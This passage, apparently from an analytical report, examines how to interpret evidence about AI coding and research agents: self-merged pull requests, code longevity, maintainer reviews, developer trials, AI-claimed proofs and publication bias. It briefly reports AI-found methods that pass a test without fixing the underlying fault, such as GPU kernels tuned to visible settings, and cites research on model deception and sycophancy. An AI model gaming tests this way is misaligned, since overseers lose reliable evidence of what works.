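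### Who approved the code, and who wrote it

A merge is weaker evidence of quality when the developer who opened the pull request also merged it. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, checked 2,019 pull requests from users of Claude Code. These users had merged 95% of the requests themselves, and 90% of the requests had no approval from any other account.

Other samples give lower figures. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that 77.5% of merged agent requests were merged by their submitters, compared with 57.6% of human ones. Amplifying found no human reviewer on 44.3% of 230 merged agent requests in larger projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human requests. The samples cover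 different projects and define review differently, so none of these figures describes agents in general. Within Amplifying's data, though, Claude Code had both the highest merge rate and the lowest share of reviewed merges, at 33.3%.

The agent may not have written all of the merged code either. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab inspected 325 merged requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent alone had made the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, the agent and a person had shared the work in 21.8%, and a person alone had made the substantive changes in 6.2%. The rest were unclear. In a similar check of 364 merged requests, Peralta and colleagues found that 15.4% involved reviewers who asked for revisions or added commits of their own. The share was 59% for Copilot's requests.

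Rejections can make agents look worse than they are. Peralta and colleagues found a clear technical failure in 35.7% of 353 rejected requests, and a reason unrelated to the code's quality, such as a duplicate request or inactivity, in 31.2%. The other 33.1% had no visible explanation, so the agent was at fault in somewhere between 36% and 69% of the cases. Alam and colleagues found that 27 of 50 unmerged bug fixes from Devin had timed out under the project's rules on inactive requests.

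### When the merge rate has no room to rise

Most of these comparisons don't separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the people who use it. To separate them, Hua studied a 19-day period in June 2026 when a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Most of the affected developers switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua compared the merge rates of 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension with those of 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

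Access to Fable 5 raised the share of requests merged within seven days by only 1.4 points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Five ordinary model upgrades showed no improvement either. But the Fable 5 users were already getting 92.7% of their requests merged before the model came out. A better model could hardly raise that figure, especially if developers merge their own requests and, as Hua suspects, mostly give agents tasks that older models can already handle.

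Merged requests per week went up by 2.4% after upgrades, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%, so a modest gain remains possible. Hua could identify the model in only about 1% of merged Claude Code requests, although those requests had about the same merge rate as the rest.

### How long merged code lasts

Merging shows that someone accepted the code, but not that it was still useful a year later. Researchers can study lasting value by following each merged line until someone changes or deletes it.

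Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tracked 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects, each for at least five months. By the end of 2025, developers had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones, counting each pull request equally. Within the same project, an agent's line was about 17% less likely to change at any given time than a human line of the same age. The difference came from agents that developers supervise, mainly Copilot and Codex. Devin's code lasted about as long as human code. When every line counted equally, a few huge pull requests dominated the results, and the overall difference was no longer statistically significant.

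*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), by the same team, runs 88 versions of the analysis to test how much such choices matter. For supervised agents, the choices changed the size of the effect but almost never its direction. For Devin, the result depended on them. Across projects, 15 of 22 versions showed its code changing sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. But lines in one project often change together, and after allowing for that, only 3 of the 22 versions still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

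Other researchers have reached different conclusions. The same paper describes one study in which human code lasted longer than code from every agent tested, and another in which human and agent code lasted about equally long but agent code needed more bug fixes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared merged requests, 2,275 from agents and 2,275 from humans, and found that the agents' requests were about as likely or slightly less likely to introduce bugs.

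The evidence doesn't suggest that projects quickly discard the agent code they accept. But all these studies begin with merged requests, so they leave out code that users and reviewers already rejected. How long a line lasts is also only a rough measure of its value, because a line may survive because nobody uses it, and a change may be an improvement rather than a repair.

### What maintainers would accept

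In March 2026 the research organization METR tested whether code that passes a benchmark would be good enough for a real project. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The code came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

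The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose code the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' average score was still 24 points lower than their score on the benchmark's automated tests. Roughly half of the AI-written code that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

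The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human solutions. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. Across that range, between roughly a third and a little over half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would contain unacceptable code.

METR gives several reasons not to read the result as a limit on what agents can do.

- The agents had one attempt and no chance to revise their code after feedback, whereas human developers usually go back and forth with reviewers.
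- The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.
- The maintainers reviewed old problems without the usual automated checks, and may have recognized some of the human solutions.
- The study covered three projects from one benchmark, with one way of running the agents.

METR told the maintainers not to penalize code that came without its own tests, which favored the agents. METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly from model to model than the benchmark score did, but it considers this only weak evidence. The pattern wasn't statistically significant when METR looked only at models that were the best available when they were released.

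### Developers who won't work without AI

Selection has made it harder to measure whether AI saves developers time. METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned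 to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Five take four hours by hand but two with AI, and the other five take two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 20, a saving of a third. If the developer submits only one of the five tasks that AI speeds up, along with the five that it doesn't, AI cuts the total from 14 hours to 12, and the measured saving is 14%. Random assignment can't correct this because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

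METR therefore thinks its new estimates probably understate the benefit, although it can't say by how much. Developers' own estimates aren't a good substitute, because developers in the first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR is now changing the study's design. Shorter, more intensive trials with better pay might persuade more developers to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but the fixed tasks might not resemble their normal work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also prevent this, but even more developers might refuse to take part. METR also plans to use surveys and records of ordinary work.

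Timing has become less reliable as well, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. An agent may take an hour but require only five minutes of its user's attention.

### Showcase builds

Companies also advertise coding agents by claiming that they completed a single ambitious project. Anyone hoping to repeat such a project needs to know about the failed attempts, the human help and the cost. Two projects from early 2026 differed widely in how much their makers disclosed.

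Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. His post *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports nearly 2,000 agent sessions, about 100,000 lines of code and a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system, though it relied on GCC, an existing compiler, for one part of the job.

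Carlini also wrote that earlier Claude models had fallen short on the same project. He designed the tests that guided the agents, and when the agents got stuck on Linux, he built a new test setup that used GCC to help locate their errors. The $20,000 covers the model calls for the final version, but not his time or the attempts with earlier models.

The software company Cursor described a larger project in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Its agents worked for close to a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor explained which ways of organizing the agents had failed, but not how much the project cost. Developers who downloaded the code found that it wouldn't compile, and Cursor had to repair it before they could run the browser. Outsiders couldn't have discovered this from the line count, but they did so within days because Cursor had published the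 code.

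## Judge records of research and mathematical discovery

A claimed discovery needs the same scrutiny as a showcase build. A reader should ask what the agent attempted, who filtered the candidates, who checked the selected result, how much of it was already known, and what people contributed. Mathematics has a big advantage because a computer can check a finished proof line by line, so some results stand no matter how they were found.

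### Proofs that selection can't undo

In October and November 2026, AI systems settled three well-known problems in theoretical computer science. On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which rules out large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about random data. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem.

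All three results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks every logical step. These are existence claims, which the proofs settle. But the proofs would be the same whether the companies had tried five problems or five thousand, so they can't be used to estimate how often the models succeed.

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the announced theorem. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* compares the two for OpenAI's refutation and finds that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, with a weaker bound that is still below exponential and therefore enough to refute the hypothesis. For Anthropic's refutation, Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's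 paper as saying that other instances of the same models reviewed the Lean proof, and that "AI models, not a mechanical check" matched it to the printed one. Copies of one model may miss the same errors, so an outside reader adds more assurance than another copy.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he trusts the proof because it already has a Lean certificate and human experts have already gone through it and understood it. Four computer scientists at MIT and Stanford have written their own exposition of the proof.

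A correct theorem can also be narrower than its headline. Szeider calculates that the algorithm behind OpenAI's main theorem tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store. The hypothesis is false, but this algorithm won't speed up any real computation. Similarly, VP ≠ VNP means that computing a quantity called the permanent of an n × n grid of numbers takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the lower limits the two companies proved grow like the exponential of (log n)^(4/3) for Anthropic and (log n)^(5/4) for OpenAI. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the number actually needed could still be anywhere in a very wide range.

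### What companies disclose about the search

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not." In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list four of his objections to the evidence from AI announcements: nobody knows how many problems the AI tried, how much computing it used, how much mathematicians guided it, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. They add that companies rarely test different models on the same problems.

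Disclosure varies widely between results. Anthropic describes in some detail how an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function. An employee who isn't a mathematician asked the model to take on the Riemann hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When he told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output.

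This account reports the failed ideas and a measure of cost, which is more than most announcements do. It also shows that a single sentence from a person can matter. If he had stopped after the 650 ideas, the project would have failed and nobody would have heard about it. The published result wasn't the one he had asked for, so whether the project succeeded depends on whether the target was the hypothesis or anything publishable found along the way.

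Physical Superintelligence used its own software around an internal Claude model for the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. Aaronson doesn't know how much the software contributed compared with the model, so the proof is hard to credit to either one.

Human credit was more contentious for work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Next Web reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours and described its result on a press call before publishing the proof. Two mathematicians working on related problems, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had published preprints with Lean proofs that anyone could check. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how the company's work began. A proof checker can't settle that kind of dispute because it has no information about where an idea came from.

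### Four thousand problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, the largest release with a stated denominator. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its internal model about 4,000 problems. The success rate is about 9% if every problem with a published paper counts as a success.

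According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. 42% of the results have complete Lean proofs.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 6% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |

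Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They also note that an earlier OpenAI announcement reported a success rate of 45%. The two rates probably come from different lists of problems. A company can raise its rate by choosing problems that experts think are nearly solved, or lower it by adding famous ones, so a rate means little without a description of the list.

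Cost figures should also account for failed attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing cost per result as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at $100 to $1,000. But the model attempted nearly 11 problems for every one that led to a result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result took about 32 hours, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000. Failed attempts could have cost more if the model ran until it hit a limit, or less if it stopped early, but either way the cost is very low for a new theorem.

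A list of the failures would tell mathematicians more about the model's limits than another hundred proofs would. Aaronson was surprised that the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture wasn't among OpenAI's results, and wrote, "Surely they tried it." If OpenAI did try it, the conjecture was one of roughly 3,600 problems on which the model fell short, though another company's model solved it within weeks.

OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians, who set out what they want from AI companies in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). For every result, they ask for the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. When a company releases many results at once, they also want it to explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. OpenAI met part of this standard. It gave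 a total and an average cost, but published prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results. It also rejected the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use.

When companies don't say how many problems they tried, people guess. After OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in August, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on an unconfirmed rumor that the company had tried about 500, which would be a 2% success rate.

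### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. It is the best place to compare success rates because many people have tried AI on the problems and several groups have counted their failures.

In early December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an agent based on its Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open on the Erdős Problems website. The agent filtered its own answers, and people then graded about 200 of those it had kept. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Of the 63, 50 answered a trivial or mistaken reading of the question, and 13 answered what Erdős had meant to ask. Solutions to eight of those 13 problems were already in the literature, so the agent had found five new solutions.

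Each of these steps removes a different kind of error. The 137 flawed proofs show that an AI filter reading ordinary prose lets through a lot of bad mathematics. A Lean check would have caught those proofs but not the 50 misreadings, because a proof of the wrong statement can be valid. Searching many problems makes such misreadings more common among the apparent successes, since a badly worded problem is often easier than the intended one.

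The eight rediscoveries show that a problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. Often the label means only that one mathematician searched for a solution and didn't find it. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten such problems, all of which were already in the literature. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly by finding old papers. This work is useful, but it is evidence of skill at searching the literature rather than at proving theorems.

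Formal statements reduce the ambiguity without removing it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had already translated into Lean. The agent resolved nine statements, which belonged to seven problems because some were variants or parts of the same problem. Only four of the seven problems were unambiguously solved. Bloom's site also marks a fifth as solved, but one part depended on how to interpret the word "density". The other two remain open. Tsoukalas and colleagues could therefore truthfully report nine resolved statements, seven problems with at least one resolved statement, or four solved problems.

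*FrontierMath Erdős*, the benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom built for the research group Epoch AI, deals with most of Tao's objections. Bloom chose 65 difficult and interesting problems that were open in August 2026, and these became 68 conjectures in Lean. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300, 72 hours of working time and no human help. A program called Comparator accepts a proof only if its statement and definitions are identical to a trusted copy, so an agent can't succeed by changing the problem.

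At launch, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four models solved none. With so few successes, the 95% interval for Astra's rate is about 0.4% to 10%, and its lead of two over any single rival could easily be luck.

| Date | Attempt | Tried | Succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | 700 problems | 13, including 5 new solutions | 1.9%, or 0.7% for new solutions |
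| Early 2026 | Public database of AI attempts | not listed | not listed | 1% to 2% |
| 2026 | Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Lean statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, *FrontierMath Erdős* | 68 conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's internal model, many fields | about 4,000 problems | 372, including about 234 full solutions | 9%, or 6% for full solutions |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* gives the rate for the public database. The problems were getting harder, which may be why the rates appear to rise slowly. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He expects that resolving any of his 68 conjectures would be worth a paper in a leading journal.

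The list of 68 also excludes anything an AI had solved by August 2026, because it was no longer open. The unit distance conjecture, which Bloom had singled out as a watershed for AI, is missing because an AI had already disproved it. This selection makes models look weaker than they would on a list drawn up a year earlier.

By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The 17 solutions cover a quarter of the list after about two months and include everyone's work, with any model and any budget. The official score of 3% covers only what one public model did with $300 per problem. When Epoch AI solves a problem in an extra attempt with more money or a different setup, it lists the solution but doesn't add it to the model's score.

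Later models may have seen the 17 solutions in training, so Epoch AI suggests dropping solved problems from the list and comparing all models on the rest. But if every problem solved by a certain date is dropped, every model tested before that date scores zero on the rest, and any success by a newer model will look like a large improvement. To make the comparison fair, Epoch AI would have to rerun the older models on the remaining problems.

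Requiring Lean proofs may also understate what models can do. A model can have a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard theorems that nobody has yet formalized there.

### Problems with unpublished answers

Another way to avoid known solutions is to use problems that experts have solved but not published. The First Proof project takes such problems from mathematicians' own research. In its first round, the organizers released ten problems to the public and didn't grade the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* describes running an internal model on all ten and sharing the attempts. Because OpenAI published the weak attempts along with the strong ones, outsiders could count both.

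The second round, held between March and June 2026, was a proper test because the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade.

This total combines the results of four systems, so it should not be read as one system's score of 70%. A problem counted as solved if any of the systems solved it, much as a coding task is sometimes counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. From the total alone, the best single system could have solved anywhere from two to seven problems. Grading was also less strict than a Lean check, since referees could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. Journals work the same way, and this kind of grading allows the test to include problems that are hard to write in Lean, but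 it makes a passing grade partly a matter of opinion.

Recent scores in theoretical physics are much higher. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations, and it got the right final answer on 49. Because the list of 50 was fixed, this is a real success rate, with a 95% interval from about 89% to nearly 100%. It doesn't conflict with the 3% on the Erdős problems, because the 68 conjectures there were all unsolved, whereas someone had already completed each of the physics calculations.

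Several of Astra's answers were first marked wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. Correcting the answer key is right, but rechecking only the answers marked wrong can only raise the score, because it misses cases where the model and the key made the same mistake. Two independent mistakes rarely agree in a long calculation with one specific answer, so the effect here is probably tiny, but it could be much larger on a multiple-choice test.

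HorizonMath, a benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a very precise reference number. Suppose an agent tries a million unrelated formulas whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one lands within a window one millionth wide around the target is 63%, even if none is correct. Requiring a match to 20 decimal places cuts that chance to about one in 100 trillion. Using enough digits can therefore make a chance match unlikely even in a large search, but a match is still evidence rather than proof.

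### Papers written by AI

Peer review is a much noisier filter than any of these. Sakana AI's 2025 announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, describes the best-known trial. The company looked through papers generated by its system, The AI Scientist, and submitted the three it thought were best to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Reviewers accepted one, with an average score of 6.33, and Sakana AI withdrew it as planned.

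The acceptance rate of one in three is for papers that people had already picked. If the system had written 30 papers and the other 27 were unpublishable, the rate without human selection would be about 3%. The team also contributed by choosing which papers to submit, even though no person wrote any of the text.

Sakana AI was fairly frank about the result, reporting both rejections and judging that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. When another AI system's paper appears at a more selective venue, as one did at ACL 2025, readers need the same numbers: how many papers the system wrote, how many were chosen by people for submission, and how many were accepted. They also need to know whether people edited the text or fixed the experiments before submission.

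### Why the best hypothesis shrinks

An accepted paper can be wrong even when everyone involved was honest, because most research outside mathematics depends on noisy measurements. Each new experiment is another chance for noise to make a wrong idea look right, whereas a proof checker rejects wrong proofs no matter how many an agent submits.

Suppose an agent tests many ideas for improving a model. Their true gains are spread normally around zero with standard deviation τ, and each experiment adds random error with standard deviation σ. If an idea's measured gain is x, its expected true gain is

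$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,x$$

If τ is 1 point and σ is 2 points, the fraction is 1/5, so the winner's gain will shrink by 80% on average when somebody repeats the experiment on fresh data. If σ is half a point, the fraction is 4/5 and the gain will shrink by 20% on average.

| Ideas tested | Best measured gain (σ = 2) | Expected on replication | Best measured gain (σ = 0.5) | Expected on replication |
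|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 points | 0.7 | 1.7 points | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 1.1 | 2.8 points | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 points | 1.4 | 3.6 points | 2.9 |

A larger search finds better ideas, so the true gain rises down each column. But with noisy experiments, the exaggeration rises much faster. Going from 10 ideas to 1,000 adds 3.8 points to the advertised gain but only 0.7 to the true gain. Making each experiment more precise helps more than testing more ideas. Testing 10 ideas with the smaller error gives about the same true gain as testing 1,000 with the larger error. This takes a hundredth as many experiments, although each one needs 16 times as much data if the error comes from sampling.

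The formula assumes that the agent's ideas are a mixture of good and bad. If none of them works, τ is zero and the whole gain disappears on replication. Controlling the false discovery rate limits how many ideas that don't work an agent reports, but it doesn't correct the size of the gains that pass, so they still need to be measured again.

This affects how to read *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026). AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

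Whether this means the agents have better ideas depends on how many methods each side could try and whether the final comparison used fresh data. Suppose the researchers contribute 28 ideas and the agents 280, and both sets have the same average quality, with τ at 1 point and σ at 2. If each side enters its best measured result, the agents will lead by about 1.9 points, but only by about 0.4 on fresh data. If the agents' best method is compared with the average human idea instead of the best one, the lead will be 6.4 points, or 1.3 on fresh data.

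The part of the agents' lead that holds up on fresh data is a real benefit, because it gives people who want a less deceptive model a better method. Running ten times as many experiments is also a fair advantage if agents can do it cheaply. But that advantage comes from searching more, and it would shrink if the researchers could test as many ideas. To compare the quality of ideas, the experimenters would have to give both sides the same number of trials or compare ideas drawn at random from each side.

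The word "well-characterized" in the title also matters, because an agent can search through hundreds of methods only when somebody has already defined the fault and built a test for it. The search can also find methods that pass the test without fixing the fault, as happened with the GPU kernels tuned to visible settings. A second test of the same fault, written by people who haven't seen the winning method, would catch many of these. Repeating the original test with new random seeds would not, because a method that exploits the test will keep passing it.

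## Allow for results that were never published

A second test can show whether one team's winning method holds up, but it can't reveal the other teams that tried something similar, found nothing and didn't publish. Readers who survey a field see only the results that teams chose to release, and the average of those results can be badly wrong even if every report is honest.

### Why results go missing

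A researcher whose agent fails to beat the baseline usually gains more from starting a new project than from writing up the old one. Journals and conferences prefer new, positive findings. Companies publish case studies to win customers, and a customer whose project failed has little reason to publicize it. Users tend to post about results that surprised them.

In trading, successes may also go unpublished. Someone who owns a truly profitable agent has good reason to keep quiet, because competitors could copy it. The trading agents that appear in papers may therefore be worse than the best ones in private use.

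To see how much selective publication can distort an average, suppose 1,000 teams each test a different trading agent. Every agent's true lead over its benchmark is 1 percentage point a year, and each team measures that lead with a standard error of 4 points.

| Results that appear | Number | Average reported lead |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 1.0 points |
| Only agents that beat the benchmark | 599 | 3.6 points |
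| Only statistically significant leads (t of at least 2) | 40 | 9.6 points |

In the last row, the literature overstates the agents' lead almost tenfold, even though no team has exaggerated anything. More data would greatly reduce the overstatement. If each team had 16 times as much, the standard error would fall to 1 point, and the significant results would average 2.5 points.

Research agents can inherit the distortion because they learn from published papers. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do science, and cites an attempt to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies, of which only 11 could be reproduced. An agent that has read about the successes but not the unpublished failures may propose ideas that laboratories have already tried and dropped.

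### What happened to published stock predictors

Finance offers the best measurements of this problem, because anyone can check whether a published pattern in stock returns continued. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 predictors from 80 studies. A predictor is a characteristic, such as company size or recent price gains, that correlates with later returns. For most predictors, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest.

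| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 0.58% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.26% | 58% |

The declines come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from what the averages imply.

The two declines have different causes. Any part of a pattern that was luck disappears as soon as the original sample ends, whether or not anyone has read the paper. A real pattern can still fade later as investors learn about it and trade on it. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the bias, because some investors see drafts before publication. They attribute the other 32 points to trading on the published research. Trading volume in the affected stocks rose after publication, and returns fell less where the stocks were expensive to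 trade.

A trading agent's returns can collapse after its developer publishes the strategy, even if the backtest was sound, because competitors copy it. A coding agent's ability to fix bugs doesn't shrink when competitors copy it, so if its score drops on new tasks, the more likely explanations are selection, memorized answers or harder tasks.

### Are most of the findings false?

In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016), Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued that researchers had tested so many possible explanations of stock returns that a new one should need a t-statistic above 3.0 instead of 2.0. They concluded that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false."

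Nobody knows how many failed tests went unpublished. Harvey and colleagues' 2014 working paper illustrates the problem with an invented example of 700 tests. In it, researchers publish 100 results, of which 50 are false, and leave 600 unpublished, of which 100 are real effects that missed the significance threshold. Selection can therefore hide real effects as well as failed ideas, and a higher threshold would hide more real effects.

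Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, reply that the bias is small, at about 10% to 15% of the original returns. They assume that true effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of τ, measured in standard errors, and that researchers publish only results with a t-statistic above 2. Published results then shrink by the same formula as a research agent's best idea, so the expected true effect is τ²/(τ² + 1) times the reported one. To match the published t-statistics, τ must be about 3, which means the average result shrinks by only a tenth. Luck alone can't explain so many large t-statistics. If no predictor worked, about 1 in 700 of those with a t-statistic above 2 would also exceed 4, whereas 74 of the 183 in their data did.

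Chen and Zimmermann also argue that Harvey and colleagues confused "insignificant" with "false". Of 296 published findings, 158 failed a Bonferroni correction, but a real effect can fail such a strict test. They calculate that Harvey and colleagues' own model implies that only about 6% of published findings are false. The 3.0 threshold assumes a tolerance of 1% false discoveries, and a tolerance of 5% would lower it to about 2.3.

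Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reached a similar conclusion with 153 predictors and data from 93 countries. In US data, 82.4% of the predictors replicated, and allowing for publication bias lowered this only to 81.5%, or 79.8% with more cautious assumptions. An earlier study had put the replication rate at 35%. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of replication. Adjusting returns for market exposure raised Jensen and colleagues' rate from 61.3% to 82.4%, more than any other step. Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar strategies.

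The timing of the decline supports the view that bias accounts for the smaller part of it. Chen and Zimmermann find that returns were about 25% lower three years after the original samples ended, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. Returns that were due to luck would have vanished within months. They attribute about 12 points of the 50% drop to bias, in line with the 12% they had estimated from 156 portfolios in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2018). The drop right after the samples ended is estimated too imprecisely to settle the matter alone, as it is consistent with a bias of anywhere from zero to 46%.

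These reassuring results don't carry over to trading agents. The original studies behind McLean and Pontiff's predictors covered 27 years on average, while some agent papers cover three months. A Sharpe ratio measured over three months has a standard error of about 2. If agents' true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, τ is 0.25 instead of 3, and the expected shrinkage is 94% instead of 10%.

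Even within finance, the bias looks much worse in research on predicting the whole market's returns, which is closer to what JPMorgan's simulated investors did. Chen and Zimmermann describe a re-examination of 21 such predictors. Only 10 still pointed in the original direction, and six were statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Tools for detecting missing results

Statisticians can sometimes infer the missing results from a pattern in the ones that appeared.

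| Method | Sign of missing results | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Funnel plot | Small, noisy studies report larger effects than precise ones | A comparable effect size and standard error from every study |
| p-curve | Significant p-values don't cluster near zero | Exact p-values from independent tests |
| Selection model | Fewer weak results than the model predicts | Effect sizes, standard errors, and assumptions about the true effects and the rule for publishing |

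A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its precision. Without selection, the noisy studies scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If the disappointing ones are missing, one side of the funnel is empty. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry, and the trim-and-fill method estimates how many added studies would restore the symmetry.

Egger's test and trim-and-fill can disagree. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), Egger's test found significant asymmetry (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no studies. The researchers judged the risk of publication bias to be low and attributed the asymmetry to the small number of studies and the differences among them. Noisy studies can also report larger effects for reasons other than publication bias. In this meta-analysis, the most extreme result came from a small study that used personalized messages.

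A related correction, PET-PEESE, fits a line to the studies' effects plotted against their standard errors and extends it to a standard error of zero. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) applied it to estimates of how design choices affect language models' accuracy, with only about six tasks per choice, and the corrected effects were small. The imaginary trading agents, whose true lead is 1 point, show how rough the method is. Their significant results averaged 9.6 points when the standard error was 4, and 2.5 points when it was 1. A straight line through those two averages gives an estimated lead of 0.2 points, while the method's other version, which uses the squared standard error, gives 2.1.

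A p-curve uses only the significant results, so it works even when every insignificant result is missing. If there is no real effect, the significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and a fifth fall between 0.04 and 0.05. A real effect pushes most of them close to zero. Like the corrections for the number of trials, a p-curve can't detect leaked data.

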